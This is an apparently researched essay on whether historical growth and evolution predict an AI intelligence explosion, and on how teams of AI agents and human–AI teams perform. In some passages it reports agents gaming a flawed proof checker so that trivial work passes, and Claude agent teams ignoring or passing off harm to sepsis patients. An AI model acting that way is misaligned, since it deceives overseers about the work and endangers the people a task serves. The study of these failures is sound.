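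In Kremer's model, the rate of invention depends on how many people can share inventions, however slowly. Connecting two equal populations should therefore speed up invention as much as doubling either one. Kremer tested the reverse case, in which rising seas after the last ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next with 0.36, then Australia with 0.026. Tasmania had the simplest tools of the four, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

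Four regions can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so Kremer puts the odds of getting this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island. But the Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which might have put it first anyway. The comparison supports a link between population and invention, but five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from that of geography.

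### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson used 54 estimates of world economic output going back two million years. He describes long periods of steady growth, each of which ended when a much faster form of growth took over.

| Mode | When it began to dominate | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
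| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The first speed-up is measured by comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains, the largest of which had doubled in size about every 34 million years. If the next speed-up resembles one of these three, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

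That range is much too narrow. Hanson also fitted a four-mode model, which matched the data almost as well, and its next doubling time could be anything from two and a half weeks to four years. The three-mode model also predicts that industry will reach growth of about 12% a year, but world output has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-term trend.

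Even with perfect data, three past speed-ups are weak evidence about the size of a fourth. If all four come from the same distribution, the fourth is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last in size, so it has a 50% chance of being larger or smaller than all three earlier ones. A speed-up from a new kind of cause, such as AI, might not come from that distribution.

### How good are the early figures?

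Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". He and Kremer both relied heavily on a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane writes in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's pre-1500 figures are little more than guesses for most countries. Ben Garfinkel says in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

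Errors in early population estimates can greatly change the growth rate. Kremer's figures of 170 million people in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500 imply growth of 0.06% a year. If the AD 1 population was actually 50% larger, the rate falls to 0.03%.

Garfinkel concludes that a single change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the reliable data, from 1500 onwards, do show continuous acceleration, and that a model with several separate modes has more numbers to adjust and so should fit better anyway. David Roodman, who has built his own model of long-run growth, made a different point in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He writes the growth rate as

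growth rate = s × (output)^B

Kremer's model has B = 1, while Roodman estimates about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC. Any B above zero leads to infinite output in finite time, so the lower estimate does not remove the acceleration. But when Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He therefore accepts that growth may have come in bursts, and that the last one may already have happened.

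The modern acceleration is well established, but the earlier ones are much less certain. History is a good reason not to assume that today's growth rate is permanent, but it isn't enough to estimate how quickly an economy with advanced AI would double in size.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky would rather study what makes intelligence grow than draw analogies between historical events, as he explains in *New report*, which introduces his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He still gives a lot of weight to one case, the evolution of humans.

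Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, though our ancestors separated from theirs only six or seven million years ago. Humans have since built cities and spacecraft, so Yudkowsky infers that modest changes to a brain can greatly increase what it can do. Large brains also use a lot of energy, so each increase in size must have brought benefits that outweighed the extra energy used. He suspects that improvements in how the brain works mattered more than size. If improvements kept bringing benefits all the way from ape to human, improvements beyond the human level would probably bring benefits too. He therefore thinks AI could quickly go from below human ability to far above it, especially once it can redesign itself.

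Yudkowsky himself asks how much of the gap comes from cleverer individuals and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors began to accumulate knowledge. The explorers Burke and Wills had modern brains but lacked the local knowledge they needed, so accumulated knowledge explains a large share of the gap.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano disputed the inference. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, and hardly at all for building technology or passing on knowledge, so they are much worse at these things than an animal with a similar brain could be. When circumstances began to reward such skills, our ancestors improved quickly because many easy gains remained. AI companies already work hard to make their systems useful, so they should leave fewer easy gains for a later system to make all at once.

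One weakness in this reply is that developers can improve only what they know how to measure or train. A language model trained largely to predict text may gain abilities that nobody aimed for, as humans did when they took up mathematics. Christiano's argument makes a sudden jump less likely but doesn't rule it out.

He also predicted a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about six times today's rate and faster than world output has ever grown. He expects weaker AI to transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrive, whereas Yudkowsky thinks those systems could arrive before AI has had much visible effect on the economy.

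In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Quintin Pope attributes the jump in human progress mainly to culture. An animal learns throughout its life, but its genes pass almost none of that learning to its offspring. A brain that made one small improvement every waking second would make about a billion in 50 years, and nearly all of them would be lost when the animal died. Over the same period, evolution would make one round of changes to the genes. Once our ancestors could teach one another, they began to keep some of those improvements, and progress became much faster without much change to the brain.

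Pope argues that AI has no such waste left to remove. Training directly improves the system that people will use, and much of the training material is human culture. He therefore expects no second jump of this kind, though he accepts that AI could still advance quickly by speeding up AI research.

The start of cultural transmission was probably less abrupt than this suggests. Chimpanzees can learn from one another, and early humans made much the same stone tools for 700,000 years. But under Henrich's formula, a small change could still have had a large effect. A slightly better brain that copied more accurately could have lowered the critical population enough for a group's skills to start improving. In that case, Yudkowsky would be right that a small change was enough, and Pope would be right about why.

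The harder problem for Pope is that AI systems don't yet keep everything they learn. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, among the abilities that today's methods still lack. An AI agent may spend a day working out how to fix a program, and another copy of the same model may have to work it out again next week. If developers found a reliable way to keep and combine what millions of copies learn, they would remove a waste much like the one Pope describes in animals.

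### How often technologies jump

Other technologies provide more cases than human evolution does. The research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends in a survey it reported in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it was worth:

size of jump in years = (new level − level the trend predicted) / previous progress per year

If ships had been getting two metres longer each year and a new one was 200 metres longer than expected, the jump would equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. For trends that grew exponentially, AI Impacts compared growth rates instead of fixed amounts. It counted a jump as a discontinuity if it equalled at least ten years of progress, and as a large discontinuity if it equalled more than a hundred.

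AI Impacts found ten events that clearly produced a large discontinuity, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include nuclear weapons, which raised explosive power per kilogram by as much as several thousand years of earlier progress. Two others are transatlantic telegraph cables, the short-lived one of 1858 and the lasting one of 1866.

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their counts can't be used to estimate the chance that an average technology will have one. A jump in one measure may also change little else, as with the George Washington Bridge, which is on the same list. Even the 1866 cable brought the cotton trade only a modest gain. Gutenberg's press is not among the ten, although European book production began to double about every 40 years instead of every 100. Over a few centuries, a lasting increase in growth rate like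 this matters more than most sudden jumps.

The survey makes it hard to argue that technology always improves smoothly. An AI system's ability could jump on some measure, but its effect on what groups can do may grow slowly as people find uses for it.

### A new kind of library or a new kind of society?

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, a language model lets people use what other people have written, much as a market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know. They consider it a mistake to treat such a model as an intelligent agent that will surpass us. AI could still change society as deeply as print did, and its effects would depend largely on who controls it and whose knowledge it leaves out.

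In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) accept this description but add that AI agents are also new participants in culture. They think nobody can predict the consequences of this by measuring how well AI imitates people.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) cite the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who described the history of life as a series of major transitions in which separate units joined into larger ones, as single cells did when they formed animals. Evans and his co-authors interpret language, writing and bureaucracy in the same way. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next step to be a society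 of people and AI agents, and reject the idea of one giant mind that improves itself.

James Evans co-wrote all three works, so they hardly represent opposing schools of thought. Scribes are a good example of how a group could do more than its members understood. But the comparison with biology is loose, because a scribe could leave for another job, while a liver cell can't live on its own outside the body.

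Evans and colleagues also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve by imitating a debate among several points of view, and that strengthening the imitation improves accuracy. They take this as evidence that intelligence is social. The finding also gives a reason to doubt that conclusion, because if one model can supply all sides of a useful argument, it may not need others to argue with.

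### When the medium solves problems

In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, Qi (2026) argues that the main difference between AI and earlier media is that earlier media only stored, moved and retrieved information, so people still had to interpret it and decide what to do. For example, a printed table can't find its own errors, nor can a telegraph improve the message it carries. Qi compares AI with only two earlier changes: the origin of life, which let genes carry information, and the origin of language.

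Qi thinks AI will have the greatest effect by copying know-how, such as knowing which experiment to try next. People have usually had to learn this from one another. The laser builders, for example, couldn't succeed from published articles alone. AI can learn some of it from records of how experts work, but published papers leave out most failed attempts. Qi expects AI systems to learn more of it once they use scientific instruments and software themselves.

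A medium that solves problems also changes Kremer's calculation, because the number of problem-solvers no longer depends on births. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They think AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, from a 2.5-fold increase in computing power for running models and a tenfold improvement in efficiency. If AI and human researchers contributed equally today, total research effort at those rates would be 13 times as large a year from now. The world's population took from AD 1 to 1940 to grow 13-fold.

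MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. But Kremer assumes that each new person has an independent chance of a new idea, whereas copies of one AI model may all have the same ideas. Research also gets harder over time. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that improving computer chips at the historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They point out that a company could increase its number of AI researchers 18-fold within hours or weeks, while training human researchers takes years. More researchers help less when everyone is waiting for the same experiment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains in fields such as drug development.

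The comparison with writing and print fails when AI systems produce results that no one knew, such as the bound of 182 on prime gaps or the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. The "cultural technology" description fits a model that helps someone find and combine what people already know, but it fits these results much less well.

### Three routes to self-improvement

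If AI can solve problems, it can work on the problem of building better AI. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways this could happen and compare each with how humans became more capable.

| Route | In humans | In AI | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Genes change over many generations | AI systems improve their own code, training methods and chips | Larger experiments, and factories for new chips |
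| Cultural | People leave tools, books and proofs for others to use | AI systems reuse one another's results, or learn from them in training | Telling good results from bad ones |
| Cooperative | People specialise, which frees time and resources for more specialists | Groups of agents divide up the work and reinvest what they save | Agents that are too alike to specialise |

Culture and cooperation produced most of the recent gains in human problem-solving because genes change so slowly. No human society has been able to use its latest discoveries to redesign the brains of its next generation. AI developers can rewrite a system's code in an afternoon, so the equivalent of genetic change could matter far more for AI.

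The chess and Go program AlphaZero shows how the cultural route can work without any change of design. It searched for good moves and trained itself on the results, which made its next search better. The rules of the game determine who wins, so there was always a way to check whether an improvement was real.

Most work has no such check. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers but had no power to stop the cheating. Henrich's arrow makers faced a milder form of this problem, since a bad arrow soon misses its target.

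Cooperation differs from sharing results because it lets people specialise. Albert Einstein might not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, even if he had owned every physics book in Europe. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much cooperation will matter for AI, because today's agents often specialise only superficially.

### A model that had never read Newton

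Genewein and colleagues offer a thought experiment about how much AI depends on the people who wrote its training material. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only the science known before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics. It would have no calculus, no law of universal gravitation and no theory of electromagnetism to build on.

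They call the possible obstacle the abstraction barrier. Today's models may be very good at combining concepts that people have already worked out but unable to form fundamentally new ones, such as force, from raw observations. If so, their rapid rise towards human ability might slow once they have absorbed what humans know. The recent AI proofs don't settle whether models can form such concepts, because mathematicians had already stated the problems and developed most of the concepts used to solve them.

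But the thought experiment sets a very high standard. No person alive in 1660 could have worked out general relativity either. More than two centuries passed between Newton's *Principia* and Einstein's theory, and thousands of people contributed the mathematics and measurements in between. A fairer test would give a large group of models telescopes, laboratories and time to build on one another's work. Even if each model stayed near human level, Genewein and colleagues think enough of them working together might get past the barrier.

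Such a group would still have to check its ideas against the world. Astronomers recognised only in 1859 that Newton's theory could not fully explain Mercury's orbit, and they had to wait until an eclipse in 1919 to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. If a model had happened to produce the right equations in 1660, there would have been no observations to show that they were better than Newton's.

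## Teams of AI agents and human–AI teams measured against the baseline

In October 2026, dozens of AI agents finished a 24-day check of the classification of the finite simple groups, a 15,000-page proof that had taken a hundred mathematicians about thirty years. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed the agents as they rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A month earlier, Anthropic had released a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2). Dozens of copies of its AI model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days.

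The best human comparison is the Feit–Thompson theorem, a 255-page part of the classification published in 1963. Fifteen people took six years to put it into a form that a computer could check (Han 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). If they had worked full time, that would be 90 person-years for 1.7% of the classification, and the whole classification would take about 5,300 at the same rate. This estimate is probably much too high, because the fifteen had older tools and other jobs. But even a tenth of it would take 13 careers, so the agents did something no single person could have done. Even at the full 5,300 person-years, the 20,000 experts in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence could have done it in about three months, if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

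People also did part of the work. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and the agents started from a blueprint. In the work on Fermat's theorem, the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng gave Claude only occasional instructions, such as to finish a certain theorem soon.

### Checking a proof and finding one

In both projects, the agents already had a proof to follow. For Fermat's theorem, they used a simplified version of the one Andrew Wiles published in 1995. They started with a theorem known to be true and a rough outline of the steps leading to it, and Lean checked whether each step was correct.

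Checking a proof still involves more than copying it, because mathematicians leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. Axiom's agents found 34 places where they had to depart significantly from the published proof. In the most serious case, the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem was flawed, and the agents had to prove the theorem another way. The project also produced one new result in group theory.

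The work divides well, but the agents needed help dividing it. Anthropic reports that Claude's first attempts at Fermat's theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, credits to Peng and three colleagues. Prove2Me kept a map of which statements depended on which others, and the agents used it to choose what to prove next. It also described each statement in plain language so they could find and reuse one another's results. The agents therefore seem to have succeeded because they had a better shared record, much as written accounts helped officials in Uruk.

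Adding agents mainly saved time. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need nearly two years to write that many. Han reports a direct measurement from a Tsinghua University-led project that has checked four theorems from the classification. Running independent tasks at the same time made the work 4.2 times as fast.

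More agents could have increased that figure, but only up to a point. The Tsinghua project's network had 30,298 mathematical statements, and its longest chain, in which each statement depends on the one before, had 458. If every statement took equally long, no number of agents could finish more than about 66 times (30,298 / 458) as fast as one agent.

### Ten thousand agents and one equation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, described in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The successful group of about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours, with no earlier proof to follow.

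OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to start from. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. This resembles the occasional contact that helped people find short routes in Bernstein, Shore and Lazer's experiment.

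The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. On average, each agent sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote some 48,000 tokens of other work for each message. They seem to have spent most of their time working separately.

It is hard to tell whether the problem needed so many agents, because OpenAI describes no attempt with a smaller group and changed several things during the project, including replacing the model with a further-trained version. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do as much work as one agent working for about 100 years. If a single agent could have done that work in sequence without losing track, the other 9,999 only saved time. But nobody has run an agent on one problem for that long, and the failed attempts at Fermat's theorem suggest that it would need very good notes to keep track of its work.

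### Why copies make the same mistakes

The simplest way to use many copies of a model is repeated sampling, in which each copy tries the same problem and the user keeps any answer that passes a test. If each of n attempts has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is Lorge and Solomon's formula for human groups.

In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues ran an open AI model repeatedly on a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts. If each attempt had had a 15.9% chance of success on every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. But some bugs were much harder for the model than others, and the same bugs are hard for every copy of a model.

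Suppose a model has a 30% chance on half the problems in a set and no chance on the rest. It solves 15% on average. Ten copies solve about 49%, and a million copies solve 50%. Ten different solvers, each with an independent 15% chance on every problem, would solve 80%.

Letting the copies talk can make them even more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly using small open models. Each agent answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing what the others had written. The researchers calculated how many independent agents each team was worth, using the same kind of formula as for people whose errors are correlated.

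On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 agents that could not see one another's answers were equivalent to about six independent agents. Teams of agents that debated were equivalent to 1.8, regardless of team size. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, debating teams were equivalent to about 1.2. Only mixing models from different developers raised this limit.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also compared debate with two controls, one in which agents saw only their own earlier answers and one in which they saw answers to unrelated questions. Reconsidering without useful input from others improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate moved that result by at most three points in either direction. Most of the apparent benefit of debate in such teams therefore comes from answering a second time.

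These figures measure variety, which isn't always desirable. Thirty agents would show no variety if they all gave the right answer. The questions were also short, so the results are weak evidence about projects in which agents divide up the work.

### Which tasks suit a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested longer tasks, in which agents had to use tools and respond to what they found. They ran 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. Each team had the same total amount of computing as the single agent, which is like comparing a human team with one person who may work as many hours as the whole team combined.

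They tried four structures. Agents could work independently, report to a coordinator, discuss everything with one another, or combine the last two. The table shows how the best and worst structures compared with a single agent on each task.

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
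| Running computer systems | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, different agents could look into regulation, news and company filings at the same time, but in Minecraft each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

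Kim and colleagues found that a team tends to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. On the office tasks, however, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and one kind of team still did slightly better. Their statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best structure for 87% of held-out cases. The AI models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

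Two other studies found that adding agents helps at first and then stops helping. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the size of a team quadrupled it. Accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27% as one team grew from one agent to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also describes diminishing returns, and recommends limiting which agents have to communicate with each other, as human organisations do with people.

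### Do more agents buy reach?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents to a team mainly helps it solve many problems faster, while its ability to solve harder problems levels off quickly. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones. He also points out that when OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, experiments per researcher rose by only 60%.

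Genewein and colleagues argue the opposite about systems at the level of AGI. They compare a group of such agents with a research institute, which can take on problems that no single polymath could. Dividing the work would let the group get past the limits of one model, such as how much text it can consider at once. Agents could coordinate through a central planner, or through prices and auctions, as people do in markets. If recent trends in hardware, investment and software continued for ten years, developers could run more than eight billion copies for each one they run now.

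A scientist's blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), objects that groups can make their members stupider as well as smarter. Genewein and colleagues would probably agree, since they warn that bad arguments could spread from agent to agent.

Naam's distinction between speed and reach becomes less clear when a solution is rare but easy to check. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, 10,000 copies have a 1% chance and a million copies have a 63% chance. In practice, the larger group can solve a problem that the smaller one can't. But if a proof needs an idea that the model would never produce, adding copies won't help.

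The studies support Naam for small teams on tasks that are hard to divide or check. They are weak evidence about teams of millions, because none of the experiments came close to that size, and Naam says the data are limited. The case for large groups is strongest in fields like mathematics, where Lean can reject nearly all the bad attempts. AI research is harder to speed up this way because experiments take time. In a model Epoch AI describes, whether AI research accelerates itself depends partly on how fast new technology raises the limit on parallel research.

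### A debate inside one model

A single model may already get some of the benefits of a group by imitating a debate, as Evans and colleagues reported. Junsol Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied the text that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write while working on a problem. These models question themselves, change perspective and settle disagreements much more than models not trained for reasoning. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27% to 55%. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, it began to argue with itself.

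This may explain why Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents gained so little from arguing with each other. All the agents in such a debate draw on the same training, so they can catch a careless mistake more easily than one caused by a fact the model never learned.

### Can agents build a culture?

Most AI models don't change after training, so an agent can pass on what it learns only by leaving something behind. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world built to test what happens when agents can do this. The agents live on a grid, where they must find food, and they can talk, reproduce and die. They can also write texts that outlast them, which later agents can read and change.

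The agents developed rules for cooperation, divided up work and tried to set up governments. Some texts went through several versions, each building on an earlier one. This looks like the ratchet that Tomasello described, with written records in place of the teaching that early humans used.

The agents' behaviour is weaker evidence of cumulative culture than it seems. They had been trained on human writing, which is full of rules and governments, so they may have been reproducing patterns from that writing. Another AI system interpreted their behaviour, and it may have identified human patterns too readily. Stronger evidence would be later generations solving problems that the first generation could not solve with the same amount of computing.

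### When no agent feels responsible

A group can also behave worse than its members would alone. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they think others are present. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in teams of Claude agents.

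In their main test, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 100 patients, the budget allowed for treating only 14, but 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to choose between staying within budget and saving lives.

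In some runs a single agent did the job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two.

Team members often didn't test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all the models, but it shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs in which agents had behaved alike in testing the program, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

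Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. The same combination worked best in a second test, recommending news articles, though diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, so a model's behaviour in one team is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

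Catching fewer cases doesn't mean the teams were less capable, because a program can catch every case by treating everyone. The teams made a different choice between the two goals, but apparently did so because nobody was looking at the whole system. That would be a problem in any task where the parts work but the whole does not.

### People and AI together

How much better human–AI teams appears to perform depends heavily on the baseline. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people working alone with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher.

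On average, AI helped at least as much as a human colleague did, and a colleague added almost nothing for people who already had AI. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce one of the very best ideas. AI also helped people think outside their own specialty. Without it, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and marketing staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared among people who used AI.

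The experiment did not include AI working alone, so it can't show what the people added. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) addresses that question by combining 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

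Two of the experiments show why. In one, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and an AI 73%, but together they managed only 69%. People who are better than the AI at a task can often tell when to overrule it, while those who are worse tend to overrule it when it is right. In Bahrami's experiments with pairs of people, the less able partner lowered the result in the same way.

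Combinations of people and AI did worst at making decisions and better at creating things, such as text and images. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI is now better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, people who check an AI's individual decisions will more often make them worse. They may add more by choosing the problem or supplying facts that the AI doesn't have.

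Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Because both sides were teams, this is a harder test for AI than beating an average forecaster, but it covers only forecasting.

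### Whose discovery is it?

All these comparisons assume that we can separate what the AI did from what people did. The Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard that can be. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. They concentrated on the outside force acting on the fluid, which most experts ignored. By 2023 they had shown that a fluid without viscosity can break down, but only under a force that was not smooth enough to satisfy the official problem.

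Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, took up this approach with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. In August 2026 they solved the case without viscosity, using a smooth force. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the great open problems. Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the dispute that followed as a test of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

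Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution for fluids without viscosity used a completely different method, while its full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. The similarity doesn't show copying, because both teams could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. Even so, the rumour gave OpenAI useful information, because anyone who hears that a famous problem has been solved knows that a solution is possible and that now is a good time to try.

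The agents found a step that specialists had looked for and missed. But they built on mathematics developed since 1934, when Jean Leray first studied the question. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

A dispute in biology is harder to settle because the earlier work was unpublished. In September 2026 Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, considered it "essentially the same finding" as work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search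 more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

Two groups can find the same enzymes independently, especially if both search public databases. A full record of the instructions given to the agents would show how much guidance they had. Repeating the search with an Anthropic model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team used Claude would show whether the agents could have found the system without the team's data.
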